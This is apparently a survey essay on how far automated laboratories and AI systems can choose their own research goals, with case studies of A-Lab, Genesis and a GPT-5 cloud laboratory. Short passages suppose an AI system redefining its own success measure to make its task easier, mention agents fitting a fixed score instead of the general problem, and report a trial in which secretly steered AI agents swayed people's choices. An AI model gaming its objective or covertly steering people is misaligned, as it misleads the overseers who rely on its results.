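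The main reply is that experiments take much more time and resources than moves in a game. If a laboratory has ten options at every step, it needs 1,110 experiments to try every line of research three steps long, and about 11 billion to try every line of ten steps. Among Volk and Abolhasani's examples of good performance, one laboratory could choose among 1.6 × 10¹¹ combinations of conditions, and others processed 30 to 33 samples an hour. At 33 an hour, testing every combination would take about 550,000 years.

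Kitano recognises the difficulty and lists three differences between science and games: the hypothesis space may be infinite, scientific knowledge is often vague or wrong, and experiments are slow and expensive. His remedies include cheaper and smaller equipment, methods that learn which hypotheses to sample, and starting with hypotheses about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. Each remedy except the equipment brings back some selection, because sampling one region of the hypothesis space involves deciding what to investigate, and restricting the search to molecular mechanisms involves choosing a research programme.

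Computer models could reduce the cost of experiments. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* treats research as a search through possible experiments, and concludes that biology needs much better models because searching on a computer is far quicker than running every experiment. With such models, a machine could simulate billions of experiments and run only the most promising in the laboratory. But this works only where the model is already reliable, and the most surprising discoveries may be ones it cannot predict.

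Zenil and colleagues recommend weighing each hypothesis's probability against the money and time needed to test it, and spending resources where the expected gain in knowledge is highest. This is the early robot scientist's cost-based selection on a larger scale. A laboratory can use it to allocate a limited budget, but measuring a gain in knowledge across different topics again requires the weights *w*.

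Kitano's argument is strongest where a test takes almost no resources, as when a computer generates mathematical conjectures and checks them numerically. Even then, a machine could produce millions of true statements that nobody has time to read. Someone would have to pick out the interesting ones, so the choice of what matters would come after the tests instead of before them. Kitano doesn't propose abandoning goals altogether. He foresees two roles for AI scientists, as problem solvers that serve their owners' values and as explorers of hypotheses that look unimportant. One of the two aims of his Nobel Turing Challenge is a machine that can make "strategic choices on the topic of research".

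### Subsidiary questions and important problems

In King's 2026 survey, a Level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have defined. People provide the high-level goals, resources and ethical limits, and decide when to review the work. A Level 5 system can identify important scientific problems for itself and create new concepts and experimental methods.

King's division gives "limited ability to set its own goals" a definite meaning. In yeast research, a system at his Level 4 could move from finding a gene to investigating what switches it on, but it would not decide to study ageing instead of metabolism. The division also answers two of the objections. At Level 4, people can still choose the overall goal, as they choose a driverless car's destination, and a goal that the system derives from a higher human goal can still count as its own.

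This division is hard to apply consistently because whether a question is subsidiary depends on the size of the original assignment. Finding what switches on a gene is a small part of explaining yeast metabolism, but it could occupy a doctoral student for years. A system given a very broad domain can therefore more easily show that it sets subsidiary questions, and the same system could be rated differently if two users gave it different assignments. A fair comparison would give systems the same broad assignment and record which questions each one added, changed or dropped without help.

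The other difficulty is the word "important". King insists that his levels do not measure scientific merit, and that a system at his Level 5 may do trivial or incorrect work. Yet he defines that level partly by the ability to identify important problems, and judging importance means judging merit. The definition could avoid this conflict by requiring only that the system choose its own problems, leaving the quality of its choices to be judged separately. Human scientists are treated the same way, since they may work on unimportant questions and still count as scientists. Experiments could then test how well the system chooses.

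King's scheme does not explicitly assign the choice of a success measure to any level. It could belong to his Level 4, since a system that answers a new sub-question may need a new way to judge the answer. But a system that can rewrite its main measure of success could also make its task easier. For example, a system searching for a stable solar cell might redefine "stable" as lasting one hour. Users who let a system set intermediate measures would therefore have good reason to keep the final one fixed.

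### Ability and permission

A machine may be able to choose its own problems even if its owner doesn't let it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give every AI agent one level for what it can do and another for what it is allowed to do. They compare this with workplaces, where an employee who is capable of making a decision may still need a manager's approval.

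In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, an agent's ability sets an upper limit on its permission. The organisation then considers the possible harm, whether it could undo the agent's actions, and who would be accountable, and often chooses a lower level. At the third of five permission levels, people supervise the work. At the fourth, they set goals, criteria for success and limits in advance, and no longer approve each step. At the fifth, they set only general policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real agents to stay at the first three levels, and describe their own data-engineering agent, which has high ability but deliberately restricted permission.

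They also explain why permission should depend on the setting. If a coding agent makes a bad change, a programmer can usually restore the earlier version. Nobody can reverse a command to an industrial chemical process in the same way. Many laboratory experiments are also hard to undo because they use up rare samples or produce hazardous substances. An agent could reasonably have more freedom to choose its own goals in a simulation than in a laboratory, even if it is equally capable in both.

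The six-level scale refers to a system's ability to set goals, so an owner's restrictions should not lower the system's level. King likewise wants to report autonomy separately from capability, because people may closely supervise a very capable system for safety or legal reasons. But outsiders cannot observe an ability that a system never uses. A laboratory that always works on assigned problems may be unable to find others, or its owner may have forbidden it to try, and its published results would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing these cases would require a test in which the system is free to choose its own problems.

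A language model that is allowed to investigate whatever it likes will name a topic, but this is weak evidence that it is able to set its own goals. It would be better evidence if the system compared several problems, gave reasons for its choices that later results supported, and abandoned choices when the results went against them.

### Should people keep the goals?

Some researchers would have people choose the highest-level goals of research even if machines could. Musslick and colleagues distinguish the *epistemic* goals of science, such as explaining and predicting nature, from its *normative* goals, which involve ethical and social values. They note that language models may help find important gaps in the literature. But society's needs change with human circumstances, and one can argue that people should always help decide whether research meets those needs. Musslick and colleagues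 also observe that scientists choose projects according to their own experience and perspective, which makes science more varied. If many laboratories chose problems with copies of the same AI system, much of that variety could disappear.

Zenil and colleagues have become more cautious about systems setting their own goals. Their 2023 preprint, *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, called for "open-ended algorithms able to set their own goals". The 2026 article still calls for systems that pursue their own experimental agendas, but with "graded autonomy", in which machines close the loop at high speed while remaining "anchored to human priorities". People could supply the context and questions of the large cycle and leave the small cycles to AI.

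This arrangement has a cost in time. Zenil and colleagues write the duration of a mixed research cycle as

*T*(human and machine) = *T*(human) + *T*(machine) + *C*

where *C* is the time that people and machines spend coordinating. They ask when a mixed team is faster than either people or machines alone. For that to be possible, the first two terms have to be each party's share of the work, because the sum could never be smaller than the time that either would need for the whole job. The formula then favours leaving high-level goals to people. A person who sets a direction once a year adds little to *C*, while one who approves every experiment adds a great deal.

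Human involvement does not guarantee better decisions. Zenil and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82% to 45.5% when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Scientists who approve research goals proposed by a machine could be misled just as easily. To keep real control, they would need enough time and knowledge to reject a proposal.

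A more drastic idea is to build an AI system for science that has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that very capable AI agents might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, so they want a system that explains the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use these theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities. Scientists could ask the system which explanation was most likely or which experiment would be most informative, and then decide what to do themselves.

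On the six-level scale, a Scientist AI that only answered questions would reach Level 2 at most, however good its theories, because people would still have to use its answers to plan and run experiments. Engineers could connect it to laboratory robots and have it repeatedly select the most informative experiment. That would produce a Level 3 system with a fixed objective, but it would also give the machine some of the power to act that Bengio and colleagues want to withhold. Their proposal is still a plan. If it worked, it would show that a machine can do excellent science without ever choosing a problem, and that a lower level of automation can be the better design.

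Kramer and colleagues see a need for systems that run by themselves but report their results in forms that scientists use, so that people can intervene with hints, goals and values. A laboratory could allow such interventions and still reach Level 4, provided it could find worthwhile questions on its own between them.

The arguments for leaving goals to people are persuasive about what machines should be permitted to do, especially where research affects people who had no say in it. They give no reason to think that machines cannot choose problems, so they do not count against a boundary based on ability. It is hard to define Level 5 without requiring a system to choose its own problems, because a system that needs people to choose them has not automated all of science. The case for requiring this at Level 4 is weaker and depends on reading "limited" as King does. On that reading, a system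 would have to raise and pursue new questions within a field that people had chosen, but it would not have to decide which field mattered most.

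## How well do AI systems choose what to research?

An AI system that chooses its own research questions may choose poor ones. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing AI systems' choices with scientists' choices, on decisions ranging from the next step in an investigation to the direction of a whole field. Most of these tests concern AI research, where a computer can run the experiments, so the results may not apply to biology or chemistry.

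### The next step

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test of the smallest of these choices, what to do next. Anthropic took records of real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before the work got back on track. It gave various Claude models only the record up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

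Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 42% to 59% for the older model and 55% to 72% for the newer one. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These figures don't mean that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic notes that it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so many alternatives would look good by comparison. To check whether the judge simply favored the models' suggestions, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The models won only about 20% of the time.

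The two results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the moments in research are detours and the rest are strong steps. The model would then win overall at a rate of

0.64 × *d* + 0.20 × (1 − *d*)

The model's suggestions would be better more than half the time only if *d* is above 0.68, meaning that researchers went astray more than about two times out of three. Real sessions also contain many ordinary steps that belong to neither group, so the calculation illustrates the effect of selecting cases and does not estimate the model's true rate.

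Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew what had followed from the researcher's step but had to guess what would have followed from the model's. That knowledge counted against the researchers in the first set of cases and in their favour in the second. A stronger test would choose at random whether to follow the human's or the model's suggestion in each case, then compare the results. Anthropic's test is better evidence that models are improving than of how they compare with people.

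Researchers also have to know when to stop. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 tasks based on the work of a research intern. The best agents succeeded at 77% of the tasks that test independent judgement, such as disagreeing with an instruction or recognising a dead end. The designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents, so the failures are more informative than the average score. Only about 11 of the tasks (13%) require an agent to define a problem for itself.

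### Many choices towards a fixed score

In a larger Anthropic experiment, agents had to make a long series of choices and deal with the consequences. The problem was roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them, deciding what to try next and sharing their findings in a common forum.

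Anthropic measured success between two limits. The floor was how well the weak supervisor performed by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model performed after training on correct answers. The score is the share of this gap that a method recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

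The two sides did not put in equal effort, since two people working a normal week have about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. But the ability to run many cheap hours in parallel is an advantage of agents, and a laboratory would want to count it when deciding whom to assign the problem. A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Some of what the agents found may have suited the particular test rather than the general problem, a common risk when a system works towards a fixed score.

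Even so, this is stronger evidence than the next-step test, because the agents ran their own experiments and the score did not depend on anyone's opinion of their plans. Anthropic writes that "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". That role included two of the higher-level choices in research, selecting the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The rubric also made the agents' choices easier, because scoring against it soon revealed a bad choice.

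### Proposing a project

An agent that proposes its own project has no set score to improve, so early studies relied on expert opinion. In 2024, Chenglei Si and co-authors compared ideas from researchers with ideas from language models. The models' ideas had an advantage at first, but Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *IdeaTaste* that it narrowed when follow-up work put the ideas into practice. An idea can look original and still fail when tried, so ratings of untested proposals may overstate the quality of the models' ideas.

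Zhong and colleagues added a different standard, the work researchers went on to do. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change). Agents that could search only this literature wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers that appeared between January and August 2026.

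A language model split each idea into five parts (the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan) and recorded which parts matched. Rarer matches count for more: each part has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of the 2026 papers that share that part with a similar paper. A part that half of the papers share has a weight of 1, and a part that a sixteenth share has a weight of 4.

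Researchers rarely duplicate one another's work, so even a very good agent would not match every paper. The agents' scores are therefore compared with a human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match one another. In machine learning systems research, the human level was 13.6%, and one group of agents running on Llama 4 Scout reached 6.0%. Across all areas and models, the agents averaged 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

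The gap varied by part. The table gives the share of 2026 papers on machine learning systems that had a match in each group. Agents in both groups had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 12.1% | 23.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
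| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Both models matched problems and motivations more often than approaches. This is partly because a problem is a broader category than an approach, and the human papers show the same pattern.

One example concerns large models made of many specialised components called experts, which take time to move into memory. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent that had identified the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which experts it would need, and loading them early. The agent's idea isn't worse just because it differs from the paper's.

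Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The difference was small for presentation (58 against 63) and large for expected success (50 against 71). Proposals with no human counterpart did worst, scoring 26 points below comparable papers for expected success. This counts against the view that the agents had found good ideas that people had overlooked.

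The comparison probably favours people. Researchers abandon many ideas that don't work before they publish, whereas nobody had tried the agents' proposals. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may have marked work down for sounding like a machine's. The agents ran on older or cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched very few papers, scored higher than the papers for soundness and contribution, although there were only 16 of these proposals. The averages may therefore understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

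METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that having good ideas and recognising them are separate skills. According to *METR*, an online summary of its work on Mythos Preview, the model rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement these insights. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses, and drew overconfident conclusions.

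### Why importance is hard to score

The importance of a research question may take decades to become clear, but a benchmark needs an answer within months, so researchers use substitutes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes earlier work that measured "research taste" by how quickly papers gather citations, other signals from the research community, and the records of institutions. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) extends such tests beyond AI to physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. It compares ten language models' judgements of papers with an index of seven measures built from publication databases.

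Citation counts reflect popularity as well as importance. Suppose one paper receives 40 citations in its first year and almost none afterward, while another receives two in its first year and 400 over the next 20. A system trained on first-year citations would rate the first paper higher. It would also tend to rate work in crowded fields higher, because more people there can cite any new result.

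Comparing proposals with later papers avoids predicting citations, but it treats whatever researchers did next as the right answer. A proposal to study a neglected question cannot score well, even if the question deserved attention. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that this method rewards matching the one path research happened to take.

Scoring AI research ideas against later papers can reward vagueness. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and asked for up to five ranked ideas. They repeated this 624 times across 52 topics and checked the ideas against later papers. The Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, according to a separate assessment. A very broad forecast, such as that researchers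 will make language models more reliable, is almost certain to come true but of little use to anyone planning a project. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from breadth.

In *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. The two models trained before 2026 matched ideas at about 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four later models, even though the later models might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

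Expert judgement has a different bias, towards familiar ideas, because a judge, human or machine, can compare a proposal only with earlier work. Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Wang, Yuan and colleagues add that open-ended judgements depend on a proposal's style and the order in which the judge reads the options.

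One benchmark requires each proposal to specify in advance an observation that would prove it wrong. Four leading models wrote proposals for 200 groups of related papers, and these were compared blind 1,200 times, with each pair shown in both orders. The models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data, mainly because some proposed better tests and measurements than others. Requiring a specific observation makes it easier to see whether an idea is testable, but a testable question can still be trivial. The benchmark also ranks the models only against one another, not against people.

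A looser form of matching gives credit for good alternative methods. In *Priced Guidance* (2026), a judge accepts a proposal if it pursues the same direction as a real paper and makes as much sense, even if the method is different. That would be fairer to the agent that proposed loading experts early. But an agent still receives no credit for finding a better direction than the real paper's.

The same problem makes this skill hard to teach. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check. Choosing a research direction has no comparable reward, because success is poorly defined and slow to confirm. Models could therefore become excellent at assigned research while improving more slowly at choosing what to research.

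### Designing the measure of success

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest round of tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which involves deciding what to measure and what would count as a good result. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*.

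Newsroom America also reports a more favourable trend, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to use. In a related test of judgement, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The scorers design evaluations professionally, so their standard was demanding and realistic, but it also reflected one organisation's needs. The models also had nothing to gain by designing an easy test for METR, whereas a model revising its own objective could gain by making it easier.

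### Choosing the direction

*IdeaTaste* includes a small experiment on what agents study when nobody gives them a topic. Zhong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1,136 proposals on automated research, the same as the number of human papers in that area. The human papers covered 200 kinds of task. Agents that knew only the field's name and definition covered 36, and giving them a list of its most common tasks and methods raised this only to 39. Agents with an assigned topic covered 125, and those that could also read one another's proposals covered 192.

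Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents have less trouble finding a community's research directions than turning them into concrete approaches. But the agents covered most of those directions only after the experimenters assigned them. Without assigned topics, they concentrated on a small part of the field. This is stronger evidence about the variety of the agents' choices than about the quality of any single choice, since each of the 36 kinds of task may have been worth studying. The lack of variety is still a practical concern for a laboratory that runs many copies of one model.

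Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, find that decision-making is the part of AI research that companies have delegated least to AI, and that people still set the higher-level directions. Their definition of direction-setting covers both which questions to investigate and which experiments to run, so the agents in Anthropic's supervision project already did part of it. They suggest tracking how much computing power agents can spend on experiments at their own discretion, which would measure how much freedom agents are given rather than how well they choose.

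When a person approves a choice, it can also be unclear whether the person or the AI made it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour. People picked that option 86% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, but argues that they may matter less than they seem. In its view, most progress in AI research comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well, and sudden insight is seldom needed. If people set the direction and Claude did the rest, each researcher could steer far more work. Anthropic also thinks that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

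The first part of this argument is about speed and would hold even if models never learned to choose research directions. Anthropic's experience also suggests that judgement will matter more as execution becomes easier. Its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so somebody has to decide which to drop.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which require the least judgement about goals.

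If a shortage of good research directions were holding Anthropic back, METR might have seen signs of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues cite the assessment among early signs that research judgement is improving, but outsiders cannot check this claim from what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

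AI systems have therefore been shown to choose hypotheses and experiments well, but only when people set the problem and the measure of success. The best evidence comes from a single project in AI research. AI systems have not been shown to choose sub-questions well, which is the next level up and the minimum that would count as a limited ability to set goals. Models can also name problems that researchers consider worth studying, but none of these experiments shows that they select problems as well as researchers do.

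## Which level have automated laboratories reached?

The strongest automated laboratories of late 2026 are at Level 3. Each works in one restricted domain towards a goal that people set, so none meets either condition of Level 4. Some famous laboratories are hard to place even at Level 3, because people did more of the work than the label "autonomous" implies, or because the machine analysed its measurements incorrectly.

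### The mobile robotic chemist

In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool put a robot arm on a wheeled base and had it carry samples between the instruments of an ordinary laboratory. The group wanted a better catalyst for using light to produce hydrogen from water. They chose the candidate ingredients, leaving the robot ten quantities to vary. A search program used the results of each batch to choose the next, much as Eve did with drugs. In eight days the robot ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

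The Liverpool robot ran a closed loop in one domain, which is Level 3. It was unusual because it had wheels. Kramer and colleagues point out that almost all laboratory robots are fixed in place. A robot that can drive up to equipment made for people could in principle use anything in the room, but this one repeated one type of experiment because its search program could only change the recipe.

### How A-Lab chooses a recipe

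A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders. People tell it which compounds to make, and it looks for recipes that produce them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe choosing the targets from compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but that a standard database of known crystals did not contain. Excluding radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, among other things, left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. They selected 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

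For each target, A-Lab proceeds as follows:

1. One program searches more than 33,000 published procedures for similar materials and proposes up to five sets of starting powders.
2. Another program predicts the temperature.
3. Robots weigh, mix, heat and grind the powders, then measure the product with X-rays.
4. If no recipe gives a product that is more than half target, a third program repeats a failed recipe at a temperature 300°C lower, then raises it in steps of 100°C, to see which intermediate compounds form on the way.
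5. It then proposes new starting powders that should avoid the unhelpful intermediates.

A reaction tends to stall when turning an intermediate compound into the target releases very little energy. For example, one route to a calcium iron phosphate passed through two intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom to drive the last step. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

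A-Lab ran a closed loop that used feedback from failed experiments. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days and, by the corrected count, made 36 of the 57 targets (63%). Thirty of these came from recipes based on published procedures, so only six depended on the feedback.

People loaded the powders, vials and crucibles before the run, topped up supplies, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with equipment faults. None of this involved choosing recipes. They also reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets, not counted in the 36.

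### Were the materials new?

The paper first appeared in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, or 43 counting the two that people finished by hand. Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly objected to the analysis. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others in examining every product. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

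The argument is about how to identify a crystal. X-rays scatter from its regularly spaced atoms and produce a pattern of peaks. In *Rietveld refinement*, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A good match supports the model, but a model of a different crystal might match equally well.

The most common difficulty was *compositional disorder*. Two metals in a crystal can occupy the same set of positions in a regular order or at random, just as black and white tiles can alternate like a chessboard or be scattered across the same grid. The calculations behind A-Lab's targets always assumed a regular order, because disorder is much harder to compute. In many cases, chemists already knew the disordered version of the material.

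Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error among the 36 products that the original paper classed as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the sample. This is not the same group of 36 as in the corrected count. Some products had more than one error.

| Problem with the identification | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
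| The structure in the analysis is not the one that was predicted | 8 |
| Nothing indicates the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Five of the products contained lead, antimony and a third metal. Their predicted ordered forms were supposedly new, but chemists had described the disordered forms in the 1980s. The ordered and disordered forms of the tin compound should give almost identical X-ray patterns, because tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally.

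Other cases were easier to settle. An ordered magnesium nickel oxide should produce a peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no peak there. The sample was probably a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data and maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

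In January 2026, *Nature* published *Author Correction*, which replaced "novel" in the A-Lab paper's title with "inorganic". Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "novel" they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They dropped one compound that A-Lab's training data had included by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive.

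The correction largely settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but the identifications are less clear. The corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so Szymanski and colleagues can call a sample a success and Leeman and colleagues can call it a long-known material without either group being wrong about its contents. The two groups still disagree about how many of the fits were good enough to trust. Szymanski and colleagues had the original measurements, whereas the critics had to reconstruct them from published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were definitive. However, a sample that is just over half target is far less pure than chemists normally require before they announce a new compound.

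### A closed loop with a wrong analysis

A-Lab's analysis is part of its loop, so a mistake there affects what it does next. A-Lab stops working on a compound when the software reports that a sample is more than half target, so a false success ends the search too early and a false failure leads to unnecessary experiments. A-Lab also keeps a database of the reactions it observes, which it uses for every target. It identified 88 reactions during the 17 days, and it skips recipes whose outcome it can infer from them. If it misidentified an intermediate compound, it could rule out a good recipe for another target.

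A-Lab chose its recipes, tested them and responded to the results without people relaying information. This is the closed loop that Level 3 requires, so A-Lab deserves Level 3 for making assigned compounds. The dispute over its results does not lower that level, because the definition does not require the results to be correct. False successes would also raise the laboratory's success rate. Finding out whether a compound was new still took several chemists and more than two years.

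Better software would correct some of the errors, including the very poor fits, but it would not help where two crystals give the same pattern. By Bayes' rule, a result that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If a known disordered compound was ten times as likely as a new ordered one before the measurement, it is still ten times as likely afterwards. A-Lab would need another kind of measurement to tell such crystals apart, and it had only the X-ray instrument.

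### Genesis

Ross King's group designed Genesis, the successor to Adam and Eve, to study yeast with many more measurements than Adam, which could measure only growth. *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to record growth, about 100 small molecules inside the cells and the activity of about 6,000 genes. People set the objective, which is to improve a computer model of how yeast cells work. The group hopes to do this for a hundredth of what it would cost a human scientist in an ordinary laboratory.

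Genesis is designed to have 1,000 tiny *bioreactors*, vessels in which a computer controls the conditions for growing cells. Each would test a hypothesis about the model, and together they would complete 1,000 cycles a day. For each experiment, Genesis could use one of about 20,000 yeast strains and add ten nutrients or other small molecules from a list of about 100. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten items from 100, so there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ possible experiments. That is far too many to run, even without including drugs or different doses.

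Choosing among hypotheses is harder here than it was for Adam, because each prediction from a model with thousands of interacting parts depends on many assumptions. When a prediction fails, any of them could be wrong. The group has some evidence from an earlier project that machines can handle this. In that project, Eve helped to build a model of how yeast changes its metabolism when its sugar runs out. The new model contained 92 more genes than its predecessors, an increase of 45%, and outperformed them.

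But Genesis was far from complete when Tiukova and colleagues described it. It had 12 working bioreactors, and the group still had to connect the instruments that measure molecules and gene activity, improve the software that forms hypotheses, and write a control system for 1,000 cycles a day. One program had already proposed 2,094 improvements to a model of yeast metabolism, but that is only one step of the cycle. In an April 2026 interview with Robohub, King still spoke of trying to scale up the experiments.

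Kramer and colleagues list Genesis at Level 3, which fairly describes its design. The parts that Tiukova and colleagues demonstrated are better rated at Level 2, because they had not yet run together as a full cycle.

### GPT-5 and a cloud laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model, GPT-5, to a *cloud laboratory*, a robotic laboratory that customers operate through software. They wanted to make *cell-free protein synthesis* cheaper, a method that produces proteins in a mixture of DNA, nutrients and the contents of broken-up cells, without growing living cells. People set the objective, the lowest cost per gram of one fluorescent protein, and GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts.

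*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes experiments run in rounds. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, kept the mixtures at the right temperature and measured how brightly they glowed. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes on possible explanations and designed the next plates.

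There were six rounds over six months, and people changed the set-up in most of them.

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | They adjusted the stock solutions because repeats of the same mixture gave very different results |
| 1 | 32 | They asked GPT-5 to rank the new ingredients it had suggested, then bought those on sale |
| 2 | 64 | Afterwards, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the preparation of the cell contents |
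| 3 | 48 | They gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more data and a paper describing the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | They kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | They introduced a new way of scoring designs |

In total, the robots tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and does not explain the difference.

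The cost of a gram of protein is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams it yields. The previous record, set by a different research group, was $698 a gram, from a mixture that cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams. GPT-5's best mixture was cheaper, at about $1,283 a litre, and yielded more protein, at 3.04 grams, which cut the cost by 40% to $422 a gram.

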